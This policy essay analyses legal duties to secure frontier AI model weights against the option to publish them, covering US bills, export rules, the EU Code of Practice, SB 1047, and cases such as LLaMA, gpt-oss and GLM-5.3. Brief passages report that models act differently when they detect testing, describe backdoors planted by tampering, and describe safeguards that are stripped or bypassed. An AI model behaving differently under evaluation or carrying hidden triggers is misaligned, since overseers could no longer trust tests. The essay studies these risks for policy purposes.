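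Export law is a possible exception to this freedom. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June. Both were hosted models. Export rules generally don't apply to software that is already public, but it is much less clear whether that exemption would protect a developer that received such an order shortly before publishing.

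### What Congress might change

Several proposals would let the federal government stop a release. For open weights, the most important detail is when the government could act, because an order to halt deployment works only if it comes before the weights go online. The same order would work on a hosted model at any time.

The House's FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* adds that the government could halt dangerous deployments. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new obligations in some of the same areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech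 Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a planned revision would allow stricter state laws.

A draft by three senators would allow the government to block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) notes that the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft. Under it, the government would need a judge's approval, and the model would have to pose an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. "Imminent" could be a difficult test for open weights, because someone might download a model today and misuse it years later.

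The American AI Security Act fits open-weight release better because the review would come before a model's initial release. Developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model, and the agency would have 30 days to examine it, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

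A fifth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, might restrict publication without mentioning it. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the Act applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and that a system offered to others must also have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The Act would probably not cover a model that its developer gave away from the start. It might prevent a company from publishing a successful model after selling access to it for a year, depending on whether the shutdown duty covers copies run by others.

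| Proposal | Latest reported status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced on 23 July 2026. Representative Lori Trahan outlined a revision on 19 November but had not released the full text. | Broadband Breakfast |
| Senate draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar | Still a draft in October 2026 | The News International |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulating among lawmakers in October 2026 | The Straits Times |
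| American AI Security Act | Introduced on 10 November 2026 and referred to two House committees | MeriTalk |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Introduced on 23 July 2026 and still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November | Broadband Breakfast |

None of these is likely to become law quickly. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump can veto what they pass. The FRONTIER Act may also lose its bipartisan backing, because its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the revisions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

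### Would the First Amendment protect publication?

A developer might argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects publishing weights as speech. The closest precedents are two 1990s cases about encryption software, which the government then treated much like a weapon when regulating exports.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeal panel in California found that source code was expression and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken. The court then withdrew the decision for rehearing by a larger panel. The government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place, so the decision has no binding force. In *Junger v. Daley*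 (2000), another federal appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that courts should consider what the code does when deciding how much the government may regulate it.

It is unclear how far this reasoning extends to model weights. Programmers write source code and read one another's, and both courts relied on this exchange of ideas. Nobody writes weights by hand or can read their billions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code. The judges in *Bernstein* limited their decision to source code and left open the status of code that only machines read, which weights resemble more closely. However, researchers do learn from weights, and the Supreme Court has given some protection to sharing plain data.

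Even if weights count as speech, the government could probably restrict some releases. Under the approach in *Junger*, it would have to show that it has an important interest and that its rule burdens no more speech than necessary. Preventing a biological attack is an important interest. It would be harder to prove that blocking one model would help, especially if people could already download an equally capable one elsewhere.

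Whether these rules survive a court challenge could depend as much on their procedure as on the danger they address. The *Bernstein* panel objected that officials had too much discretion, faced no firm deadline and were not subject to review by a court. Anthropic's draft meets these objections best, because the government would have to persuade a judge before it could stop a release. The American AI Security Act at least sets a deadline and lets the developer publish if the government misses it. The Senate draft is more open to such a challenge, because the developer could sue only after the government had blocked the model.

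## Is it coherent to require protection for weights the developer may give away?

A critic could call the laws on weight security incoherent because a theft gives the weights to one more party, while publication gives them to everyone, including the thief, other criminals and foreign intelligence services. Any of them could do with a downloaded copy whatever the thief could do with a stolen one. Legislators who allow publication have therefore accepted all the harm that a theft could do and more, so it is hard to see why they should make companies pay to prevent theft.

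Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry a great deal about theft, but they agree with part of this. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that publishing weights that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than states to use such weapons. They still want companies to secure their weights, and they want governments to agree never to allow the release of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. A legislator who accepts the charge of incoherence could follow them and restrict publication or could drop the security duty, since the charge alone doesn't favour either course.

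The charge also assumes that only harm counts, that theft and publication involve the same model on the same day, and that a developer that may publish its weights will do so. There are five replies, and they vary a lot in strength.

### Theft brings few of the benefits

Publication helps researchers, small companies and people who need to run a model on their own computers, while a theft helps almost nobody except the thief. Legislators can therefore reasonably accept the risk of publication and refuse the risk of theft, even if the risk of theft is smaller. For example, if publishing a model does 10 units of harm and 12 of good, and a theft does 4 units of harm and no good, the theft is worse overall even though it does less harm.

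This reply works only if publication does more good than harm. California doesn't require anyone to establish that before a release, so the reply can't justify the law in every case it covers. It also leaves out that a developer can still publish after a theft, and the public then gains as much as it would have without the theft.

### Defenders cannot study what only a thief has

Once a model is public, defenders can use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and researchers can measure what it can do. If a criminal group has the only copy outside the company, its victims may not know what they are facing.

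Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 shows how a head start can help defenders. The model could build complete cyberattacks without human help, so Anthropic at first gave access only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. A thief who had copied the weights in the first week could have searched for the same flaws at the same time, and would have needed only one that nobody had fixed. The figure comes from Anthropic, and finding a flaw is easier than getting everyone to install the fix, but defenders probably did gain an advantage.

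The reply that theft is a problem because defenders lack the model may imply that a developer who discovers a theft should publish the weights at once so that everyone can catch up. That would help only if defenders gained more from publication than all the new attackers did. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gives reasons to doubt that they would. Defenders have to guard every route because an attacker needs only one to succeed. They also hesitate to put unreliable AI tools into their most important systems. Zhang cites an early poll of experts that suggests AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

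### The stolen version may lack safeguards

Soon after its release, a published model may be about as dangerous as a stolen raw checkpoint that lacks its safety training, because people can undo that training once the weights are public. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes how Anthropic's researchers did this to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. The altered model refused fewer requests and could still do most of its normal tasks.

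More durable safeguards don't fix the problem with the reply. If a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data before training starts, every checkpoint has the same gaps in its knowledge, including the one the thief takes.

An early checkpoint may also be less capable. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that Z.AI credits later training for the improvement. A thief who took only the base model would have missed the training that made GLM-5.3 good at cyberattacks.

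The reply is stronger when a developer plans to keep some abilities out of the public version permanently. Tse and colleagues mention research that confines chosen abilities to separate parts of a model during training. The developer can then publish the model without those parts, but a thief could take the complete model. So far, researchers have shown this technique only at small scale.

### Security keeps the decision open

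A developer that is still testing a model doesn't yet know whether it should publish the weights. If the results are bad, it can keep the weights private. If the weights leak during testing, it loses that choice, because nobody can get the copies back. Economists call the benefit of being able to wait for information before taking an irreversible step "option value". This is the best answer to the charge of incoherence, because a developer that is allowed to publish may still have good reason not to.

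Hendrycks and colleagues worry about employees who might leak weights because they believe everyone should have access to the technology. Such an employee decides on everyone's behalf to release the model, possibly before anyone has finished testing it, and doesn't have to justify the decision to a regulator or a board.

A leak also removes the options between secrecy and publication, such as allowing downloads only by approved users, which Tse and colleagues recommend considering.

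The value of waiting depends on how much the tests can reveal. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang, who cites him, adds that even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so a developer may miss a dangerous ability.

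Even a good test has no value of this kind if the developer would ignore the result. For example, if a company has promised its investors an open release by a fixed date and will keep that promise whatever happens, it has no decision about release left to protect.

### Security also prevents tampering

Someone who breaks into a developer's systems might change the weights instead of copying them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a state could plant or blackmail an employee to alter a rival's weights or training data, or use hackers to degrade the training. Training results are hard to predict even without interference, so the developer might not recognise poor results as sabotage. An attacker with the same access could also train in a hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase triggers.

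Permission to publish doesn't weaken this reason for security, because a developer that gives away its model hasn't agreed to let a stranger alter it first. Tampering is more serious if the developer plans to publish. Tse and colleagues point out that many products may depend on a few open-weight models, so one flaw can cause failures in all of them.

However, preventing tampering takes less than the current laws require. The developer has to control who can change the weights and check that the file it publishes is the one it tested. It doesn't have to stop anyone from reading or copying the file. California's law covers both "modification" and "transfer" of unreleased weights, but the need to prevent tampering supports only the rule on modification.

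### If publication is only days away

Suppose a developer finishes its tests on Friday and decides to publish on Monday, but a thief copies the weights on Saturday. Which of the five replies would still give the developer a reason to have stopped the thief?

Tampering remains just as dangerous, because a change made on Saturday would reach every user on Monday. The missing safeguards still matter if the thief took a version that the developer never meant to publish, but not if he took the one due out on Monday.

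The reply about benefits is much weaker here, because the public still gets the benefits on Monday as planned and the thief has gained two days. The option value is also gone, unless the developer might still learn something over the weekend that would change its mind.

The thief's private advantage shrinks to two days, but in computer security two days can matter. Kumari reports a test in which Anthropic used a smaller version of GLM-5.3 to combine two publicly known flaws, one of them in the Chrome browser, into a working attack. It took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, and cost $20.40. A thief with enough hardware could run many such jobs in two days. In biology, two days would probably make no difference, since laboratory work takes far longer.

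An ideal law might therefore relax the duty of secrecy once the developer has made a final decision to publish, while keeping the rules against tampering. But a regulator would find it hard to tell when a decision was final, and companies do change their plans. Keeping the duty in place until publication gives a clear rule, because everyone can check the date, and that justifies a few extra days of secrecy.

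### A worked example

An example with invented numbers makes the argument about option value easier to assess. Suppose that a new model has a 0.1 chance of being dangerous, and that its weights have a 0.2 chance of leaking before testing ends. If the weights of a dangerous model get out, by any route, the loss is 100. Releasing the model brings a benefit of 5. Assume for now that the tests are perfect.

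A careful developer publishes safe models and withholds dangerous ones. Nine times out of ten the model is safe and publishing it brings a benefit of 5, so the expected value without leaks is 4.5. If leaks are possible, the chance that the model is both dangerous and leaked is 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. This risk lowers the expected value by 2, to 2.5, so security that prevented every leak would be worth 2. A leak of a safe model does no harm here, because the developer was going to publish it anyway.

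A reckless developer publishes the weights regardless of what the tests show. It always gets the benefit of 5 but faces an average loss of 10, so its expected value is −5. Preventing a leak during testing adds nothing to that value, because the developer would publish the same weights a little later anyway.

Most real developers are probably somewhere in between. The value of perfect security is the chance of a leak, times the chance that the model is dangerous, times the chance that the developer would find the danger and withhold the model, times the loss. If the tests catch only half the dangerous models, security is worth 1 instead of 2.

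With tests that poor, the developer arguably shouldn't publish at all. Out of 100 models, 10 would be dangerous and the tests would catch 5 of them. Of the 95 that passed, 5 would be dangerous, or about 5.3%. The expected loss from publishing a model that passed would be about 5.3, slightly more than the benefit of 5. In this example, better tests would do more good than better security, although they would also make security more valuable.

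Even when publication is certain, security can still help if the delay makes the model less harmful. Tse and colleagues argue that whether a model is acceptable may depend on how well society can withstand its misuse at the time of release. Suppose defenders repair enough software during the testing period to reduce the loss from 100 to 60. A developer that publishes regardless then has an expected value of −1 without leaks and −1.8 with them, so security is worth 0.8.

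| What happens | Expected value without leaks | Expected value with leaks | Value of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect tests, and the developer withholds dangerous models | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Tests catch half of dangerous models, and the developer withholds those | −0.25 | −1.25 | 1 |
| The developer publishes whatever the tests show | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| The developer publishes whatever the tests show, but the delay reduces the loss to 60 | −1 | −1.8 | 0.8 |

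Keeping weights secret before publication is worthwhile if a bad test result would stop the release, or if the delay makes the release safer. Requiring developers to protect weights they may later publish is therefore more coherent under the EU's Code of Practice than in California. The Code makes release depend on a risk judgment, whereas a developer in California can satisfy the security duty without ever considering whether to keep the model private.

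The loss in the example should include only the harm that the leak adds. Özcan and colleagues note that one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If a similar model is already public, the loss may be much less than 100.

### LLaMA and miqu

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of a language model called LLaMA to researchers who applied for access, under a noncommercial licence. In early March, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread quickly. In July, Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for most people and businesses to use.

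Meta's decision to give away Llama 2, a different and better model, four months after LLaMA leaked does not show that protecting LLaMA was pointless. The leak took away Meta's choice to keep LLaMA among researchers. Meta published Llama 2 after months in which everyone could see what people did with the leaked model, so that decision doesn't show what Meta would or should have done with LLaMA in March, when it knew less.

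The leak doesn't seem to have led to a catastrophe. Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by July 2025, although they warn against treating this as evidence of safety. In the worked example's terms, the chance that LLaMA was dangerous was probably far below 0.1, so protecting it to preserve the option of withholding it would have been worth little. The case is better evidence about how weights escape. Meta had shared them with many people outside the company, and security on its own servers could not have stopped one of them from passing on a copy.

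A similar leak affected the French company Mistral in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model and said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The leaked file was compressed and had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace a copy.

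Mistral had already published the weights of other models, so it clearly had no general objection to strangers having them. It had reserved miqu for some of its customers. A legal duty to protect miqu would mainly have protected Mistral's revenue, and Mistral already had good reason to do that itself. The public-safety argument applies only to models with some real chance of being dangerous, which is a reason to limit security duties to the most capable models, as current laws try to do with computing thresholds.

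### OpenAI's tests before gpt-oss

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss fits the option argument much better. In July 2025, chief executive Sam Altman postponed the release to allow more safety tests, and pointed out that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI published them on 5 August.

The company's researchers fine-tuned the model for harmful work in biology and computer security to see what an attacker could do with it. They compared the fine-tuned version with OpenAI's closed models and with open-weight models already available.

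The results gave some cause for concern. In one test of practical biological knowledge, the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, according to Zhang. The best models in the test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. But DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, whose weights anyone could already download, did about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release might add some new biological capability, but the altered versions had stayed below its danger threshold, and it went ahead with the release.

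A leak in mid-July would have made this assessment pointless. Security has to be judged by what OpenAI knew then, when the model might still have crossed the threshold, even though in hindsight a leak would have done little harm because the same weights became public about three weeks later. It is uncertain whether OpenAI would have cancelled a release it had already announced.

Tests of this kind create another reason for security. To learn how dangerous a model could become, the developer has to train versions that are as dangerous as it can make them. It does not intend to publish those versions, so they need protection even after the ordinary model is public. Protecting them has limited benefit, because a skilled attacker could repeat the training on the published weights, but stealing the trained versions would save him that work.

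### Z.AI's two weeks with GLM-5.3

Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 through its own services on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article in the German technology press, the company said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. It published the weights on 28 August.

Z.AI's figures suggest that the concern was genuine. The model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. On CyberGym, which tests the ability to find flaws, it scored 84.5%, up from 77.2%. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, present the release as an example of good practice. Selected security partners first examined the model under controlled conditions. Z.AI then widened access and published the weights only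 after completing its safety evaluations.

It is less clear that the evaluations could have stopped the release. Z.AI said at launch that the weights would follow in two weeks, after further tests. A company that announces a release date before it has the test results has probably mostly decided to release. Z.AI still had some room to postpone, and might have done so if the partners had found something alarming. But if publication was practically certain, the two weeks are like the last row of the worked example, and their value depends on what defenders did in that time.

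The delay doesn't seem to have produced strong safeguards. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. They acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and sells closed models, so independent confirmation would be useful. The model's abilities are less disputed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged it the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity.

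*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of cyberattacks. A company with permanent restrictions needs to secure its weights for as long as the model remains dangerous. Z.AI needed to keep its weights secret for only two weeks, because after that anyone could download them.

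### Trade secrets and software flaws

Other areas of law and practice also protect information that its owner may publish. Trade secrets are the most familiar case. A company may publish its secret recipe, but someone who steals the recipe while it is still secret breaks the law, and few people would call this incoherent. In the United States, the information is protected only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and the protection ends when the owner publishes it.

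The comparison with trade secrets shows that a company can consistently guard something now and give it away later, but it can't justify a legal duty to guard it. Trade secret law protects the owner, so the owner's consent removes the injury. Laws on weight security are meant to protect the public, who might suffer from a cyberattack or an epidemic and have not consented. Trade secret law also requires "reasonable measures" only as a condition for suing. A company that leaves its recipe on a park bench may lose its legal protection, but it hasn't broken the law. A large developer that did the same with its weights in California might well have broken its own framework and could face a penalty.

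Embargoes on software flaws are a closer match. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the people who maintain the software and keeps the details secret until they have repaired it or a deadline has passed, often 90 days. The secrecy protects the public, and everyone expects publication to follow. Someone who leaked the details in the second week could do serious harm, even though anyone would be able to read them in the fourth month. The comparison answers the charge of incoherence in cases where publication is certain.

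The comparison fails on what people can do during the delay. An embargo gives someone time to repair a particular flaw, and disclosing the flaw does little harm once most users have installed the repair. No one can issue a repair for a model's general ability to find flaws or explain biology, so delay can only help people prepare for some of the ways others might use the model. An embargo also normally ends when the repair is ready or an agreed deadline passes, whereas a developer can end its duty to protect a model's weights at any time by publishing them.

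GLM-5.3 involved both kinds of secrecy. Z.AI said that its work with Chinese security teams had uncovered 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and that it rated 1,097 of the flaws medium or high severity. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that only 53 of the findings were public at launch and the rest were under embargo while the company notified the projects. Two weeks later, anyone could download the model and use it to search the same projects for flaws. Volunteers maintain many open-source projects and could hardly have repaired thousands of flaws in that time, so if the delay was meant to protect the projects, it was probably too short.

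## How does one developer's published model change another developer's security duty?

In the EU, a developer can be freed from its duty to secure a model when another company publishes a more capable one. Commitment 6 of the Code of Practice exempts a model if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. This wording comes from *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online copy of the text.

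The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a weak model when a stronger one is free. The experts who led the drafting made a related argument in a statement published with the European Commission's text, asking the Commission to apply the duties for models with systemic risk only to dangers specific to the frontier of capabilities. The exemption uses a lower bar than the frontier, because it compares a model only with the best published model. A company's closed model can therefore be well behind its competitors' closed models and still need protection. A model that equals the best published one also needs protection, because the exemption covers only inferior models.

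The exemption removes only Commitment 6, so the signatory must still assess the model's risks, decide whether they are acceptable and report serious incidents. It must also comply with the AI Act, whose cybersecurity duty has no such exemption. According to Zacherl's copy of the Code, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A signatory that left an exempt model unprotected might have to persuade a court that having no protection was "adequate". California's SB 53 has no similar exemption, so a large developer there must describe how it secures an unreleased frontier model even if anyone can download a better one.

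### What "inferior" could mean

Commitment 6 doesn't specify whether a model must be inferior overall or in every dangerous domain. Suppose a closed model is better at biology than any published model but worse at programming, mathematics and most other things. It would be inferior overall, but someone planning a biological attack would still want to steal it.

The better reading is that a model must be inferior in every domain that could create a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's text, signatories are to interpret the commitments in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate such risks, and an average across domains could hide the ability that makes a model worth guarding. The text also calls for measures proportionate to the risk. A company could cite this in favour of an easier test, but the argument is weak if that test would leave a model unprotected for being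 bad at programming even when it is the most dangerous model in biology.

The words "at least one model" create a smaller problem. If one published model is better at biology and another is better at computer security, a closed model that comes second in both may not be inferior to either. The security duty would then still cover the closed model, even though an attacker could download both published models. Securing it would help only against attacks that need both skills in a single model.

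The commitment also doesn't specify how to compare the models. A fair test would give both models the same tools and computing time, which can affect what a model achieves, and would treat their safeguards the same way. Tse and colleagues argue that a published model should count as being as capable as a well-resourced attacker could make it by fine-tuning. A thief could fine-tune a stolen model too. If a developer tested its own model with refusals intact against a published model without them, its own would look weaker than it would be in a thief's hands. Leaving refusals intact only in the published model would understate what attackers can already get from it, and would keep the security duty in place for too long.

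The commitment also doesn't specify who makes the comparison, so the signatory will presumably do it first and the EU's AI Office may question the result. A company that wants to save money on security has a reason to underrate its model, but it also has a reason to promote the model's strengths to customers. If it tells them that its model beats every open competitor, it will struggle to convince a regulator that the model is inferior.

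Commitment 6 calls for protection "along the entire model lifecycle", which suggests that a developer should secure a model from the start of training if it expects the finished version to be better than the best published model. On a literal reading, the model would be exempt until it overtakes the published one. That would be poor security, because a thief with enough computing power could take an early checkpoint and continue the training.

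### The American export rule of January 2025

The US government used a similar comparison in its first export control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. The control, classified as ECCN 4E091, applied to exports to every country, but companies based in the United States and 18 listed partners could often use an exception if they met security conditions.

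Two notes limited the control. The first left out published weights, and also models that someone had derived from published weights with a limited amount of extra training. The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the number calculated under the second note, whichever was higher. (The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.)

The second note excluded closed models weaker than the best published one. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that someone who could download the best open model would have "no incentive to divert" the weights of a lesser closed one. The same reasoning supports the European exemption. The Bureau also wanted to reduce the cost of the rule for closed developers.

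The note measured weakness by the computing power used in training. Regulators would use an aggregate of widely used benchmarks to find the most capable published model. They would then estimate how many operations someone would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. The control did not apply to any closed model trained with fewer operations than this estimate. The effective threshold was therefore 10^26 operations or the estimate, whichever was larger, and an analysis in the National Law Review described it as rising with each better open model. To give exporters certainty, the estimate could not fall later when training methods improved.

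When the rule appeared, the second note made no practical difference, because no published model was known to have used more than 10^26 operations. But if a company had later published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would no longer have been subject to the control.

The closed model in the example could have been more capable than the published one and still have been exempt, because the note measured training operations rather than ability. The Bureau of Industry and Security itself observed in the rule that closed developers had private techniques that produced more capability from the same computing power. One provision reduced this problem. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data generated by another closed model, the developer also had to count the operations used to train that other model. The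 rule would therefore have covered some small models that got their abilities from a large one.

The American rule was clearer than the Code about who decides and how to compare models. Exporters could classify their own models using official guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or they could ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for a ruling. But the comparison was based on overall performance, so a model that was mediocre in general and exceptional at biology could have been exempted because of its aggregate benchmark results. An early version of California's SB 1047 also included a route to exemption based on benchmark comparisons.

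The control never operated in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The department called this a rescission, but a decision by Congress's audit office a year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), found that the rule was still legally in effect. In mid-November 2026, the department issued a new rule formally rescinding it. The rescission takes effect on publication in the Federal Register, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 November as the expected publication date.

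### How long a frontier model would stay covered

Under the European exemption, the duty to secure a closed model lasts until a published model overtakes it. Suppose, for illustration, that the best published model is four months behind the frontier and that both improve by 15 points a year on a general index of capabilities. The gap is then 15 × 4/12, or 5 points, and on the overall reading the duty would cover a model that reaches the frontier today for about four months.

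The 15 points cancel out, because faster progress widens the gap and also closes it sooner. The answer changes if published models improve at a different rate from closed ones, or if the closed model starts slightly behind the frontier.

| Assumptions | Lead over the best published model | Time until the exemption applies |
|---|---|---|
| Model at the frontier, published models gain 15 points a year | 5 points | 4 months |
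| Model at the frontier, published models gain 20 points a year | 5 points | 3 months |
| Model at the frontier, published models gain 10 points a year | 5 points | 6 months |
| Model 2 points behind the frontier, published models gain 15 points a year | 3 points | 2.4 months |

The domain-by-domain reading keeps the duty in force longer, because the duty lasts until published models catch up in every domain. If published models are four months behind overall but seven months behind in cyberattacks, the developer's model stays covered for at least seven months under this reading. The overall reading would lift the duty three months before attackers could download a model equally good at hacking.

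Differences of this kind are plausible. In the biology test that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss, published models performed almost as well as the company's best closed model. That was a single test, run more than a year ago, and it did not measure the lag in computer security.

The calculation also simplifies several things. Published models improve in jumps, so the duty would end on the day of a particular release, which might come after one month or ten. Studies of the lag usually have to count from a closed model's public release, but the security duty starts earlier. A developer that kept a finished model to itself for three months before selling access would need to guard it for seven months in the first case in the table. Published models may also do better on well-known benchmarks than in real use, and a comparison based on benchmarks would then end the duty too soon.

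The largest uncertainty is whether companies will keep publishing their best models. The lag between closed and published models depends on the decisions of a few companies. If they stopped publishing, the threshold for the security duty would stay where it was, and every closed model above it would remain subject to the duty indefinitely.

### When the better model comes from abroad

A company's release can lift the duty even if the company hasn't signed the Code and isn't based in the EU. The US government assessed Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model in computer security. If it also led in the other dangerous domains, closed models weaker than GLM-5.3 became exempt on the day Z.AI published it, whoever owned them. Such an exemption doesn't require the AI Office's agreement or any action by the affected signatories.

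This makes European security requirements depend on the least cautious capable publisher in the world. That dependence is uncomfortable, but a regulator can't avoid it by ignoring foreign releases. A criminal in Europe can download a Chinese model as easily as a European one, and requiring a company to secure a less capable model would not stop him. The regulator has lost control over the danger, and keeping the duty in place would not restore it.

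The same logic applies to leaks, since the Code doesn't specify who has to make the parameters available. If a thief posted a leading company's weights online, that company's security failure could relax the duties of all its weaker competitors.

However, the exemption is broader than its rationale justifies. When a stronger model is freely available, people have little reason to steal a weaker one, but they have just as much reason to tamper with it. Commitment 6 covers unauthorised access as well as theft, and the exemption removes the whole commitment. A better exemption would drop only the measures that keep weights secret and retain those that prevent unauthorised changes to them.

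A closed model can also be more useful to a thief than a stronger published one. The best published model may need a room full of expensive hardware, so a criminal without a data centre might prefer a slightly less capable closed model that runs on a single computer. A rival developer might learn more about training techniques from an efficient small model than from a large published one.

This may matter little in practice, because companies usually have commercial reasons to protect their closed models anyway. The exemption probably has more effect on expensive measures that a company would not otherwise take, such as defences against insiders.

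### Can small steps add up to a large risk?

The exemption applies the concept of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Tse and colleagues accept this approach for decisions about publication. They consider the added risk minimal if a new open model offers only capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get. However, they note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

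They also give the main objection to it, which is that small increases can build up over successive releases even if each one looks acceptable. Suppose each new open model raises the expected harm from misuse by 5% over the one before. After ten releases, the expected harm is 63% higher. Each developer compared its model only with the last one, so nobody decided to accept an increase of that size.

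This objection is much stronger against decisions to publish than against the exemption. An exempt model is by definition less capable than one already public, so a leak would not raise the best capability available to attackers. That capability rises when a developer publishes a model more capable than any already public, and securing weaker models does not reverse the increase.

If developers compare their models loosely with publicly available ones, treating "roughly as good" as "inferior" or relying on an average score that hides a strength in biology, each leak of a supposedly exempt model can give attackers slightly more capability. The leaked model is then publicly available and may exempt others in turn. A strict comparison in each dangerous domain would prevent this.

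Even a strict comparison doesn't limit how dangerous the exempt models can become. If published models became far more dangerous than today's, closed models that a regulator would once have wanted heavily secured would become exempt from the security duty. A limit on the total danger has to come from the rules on publication. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed what they should be willing to release. The Code's requirement to judge a model's risks acceptable could also limit the danger, provided that signatories don't treat the latest open model as proof that the next one is safe.

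## How far did the open-source opposition to California's SB 1047 turn on weight security?

The open-source opposition to SB 1047 had little to do with weight security. Opponents mainly feared that a developer who published a powerful model would be held responsible for what others did with it. The bill also required developers to protect their weights, and an early version of that requirement was hard to reconcile with publishing them, but this was not the main critics' focus.

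Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024 to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause $500 million of damage. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The most advanced models of the time used roughly a tenth of that computing power, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, so both sides were arguing about models that did not yet exist.

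### How the security clause changed

The 8 April 2024 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to have cybersecurity protections in place before it began training. These protections had to prevent unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification, including theft and "inadvertent release or escape of the model weights from the developer's custody". They also had to suit the risks, including attacks by highly skilled, well-funded groups.

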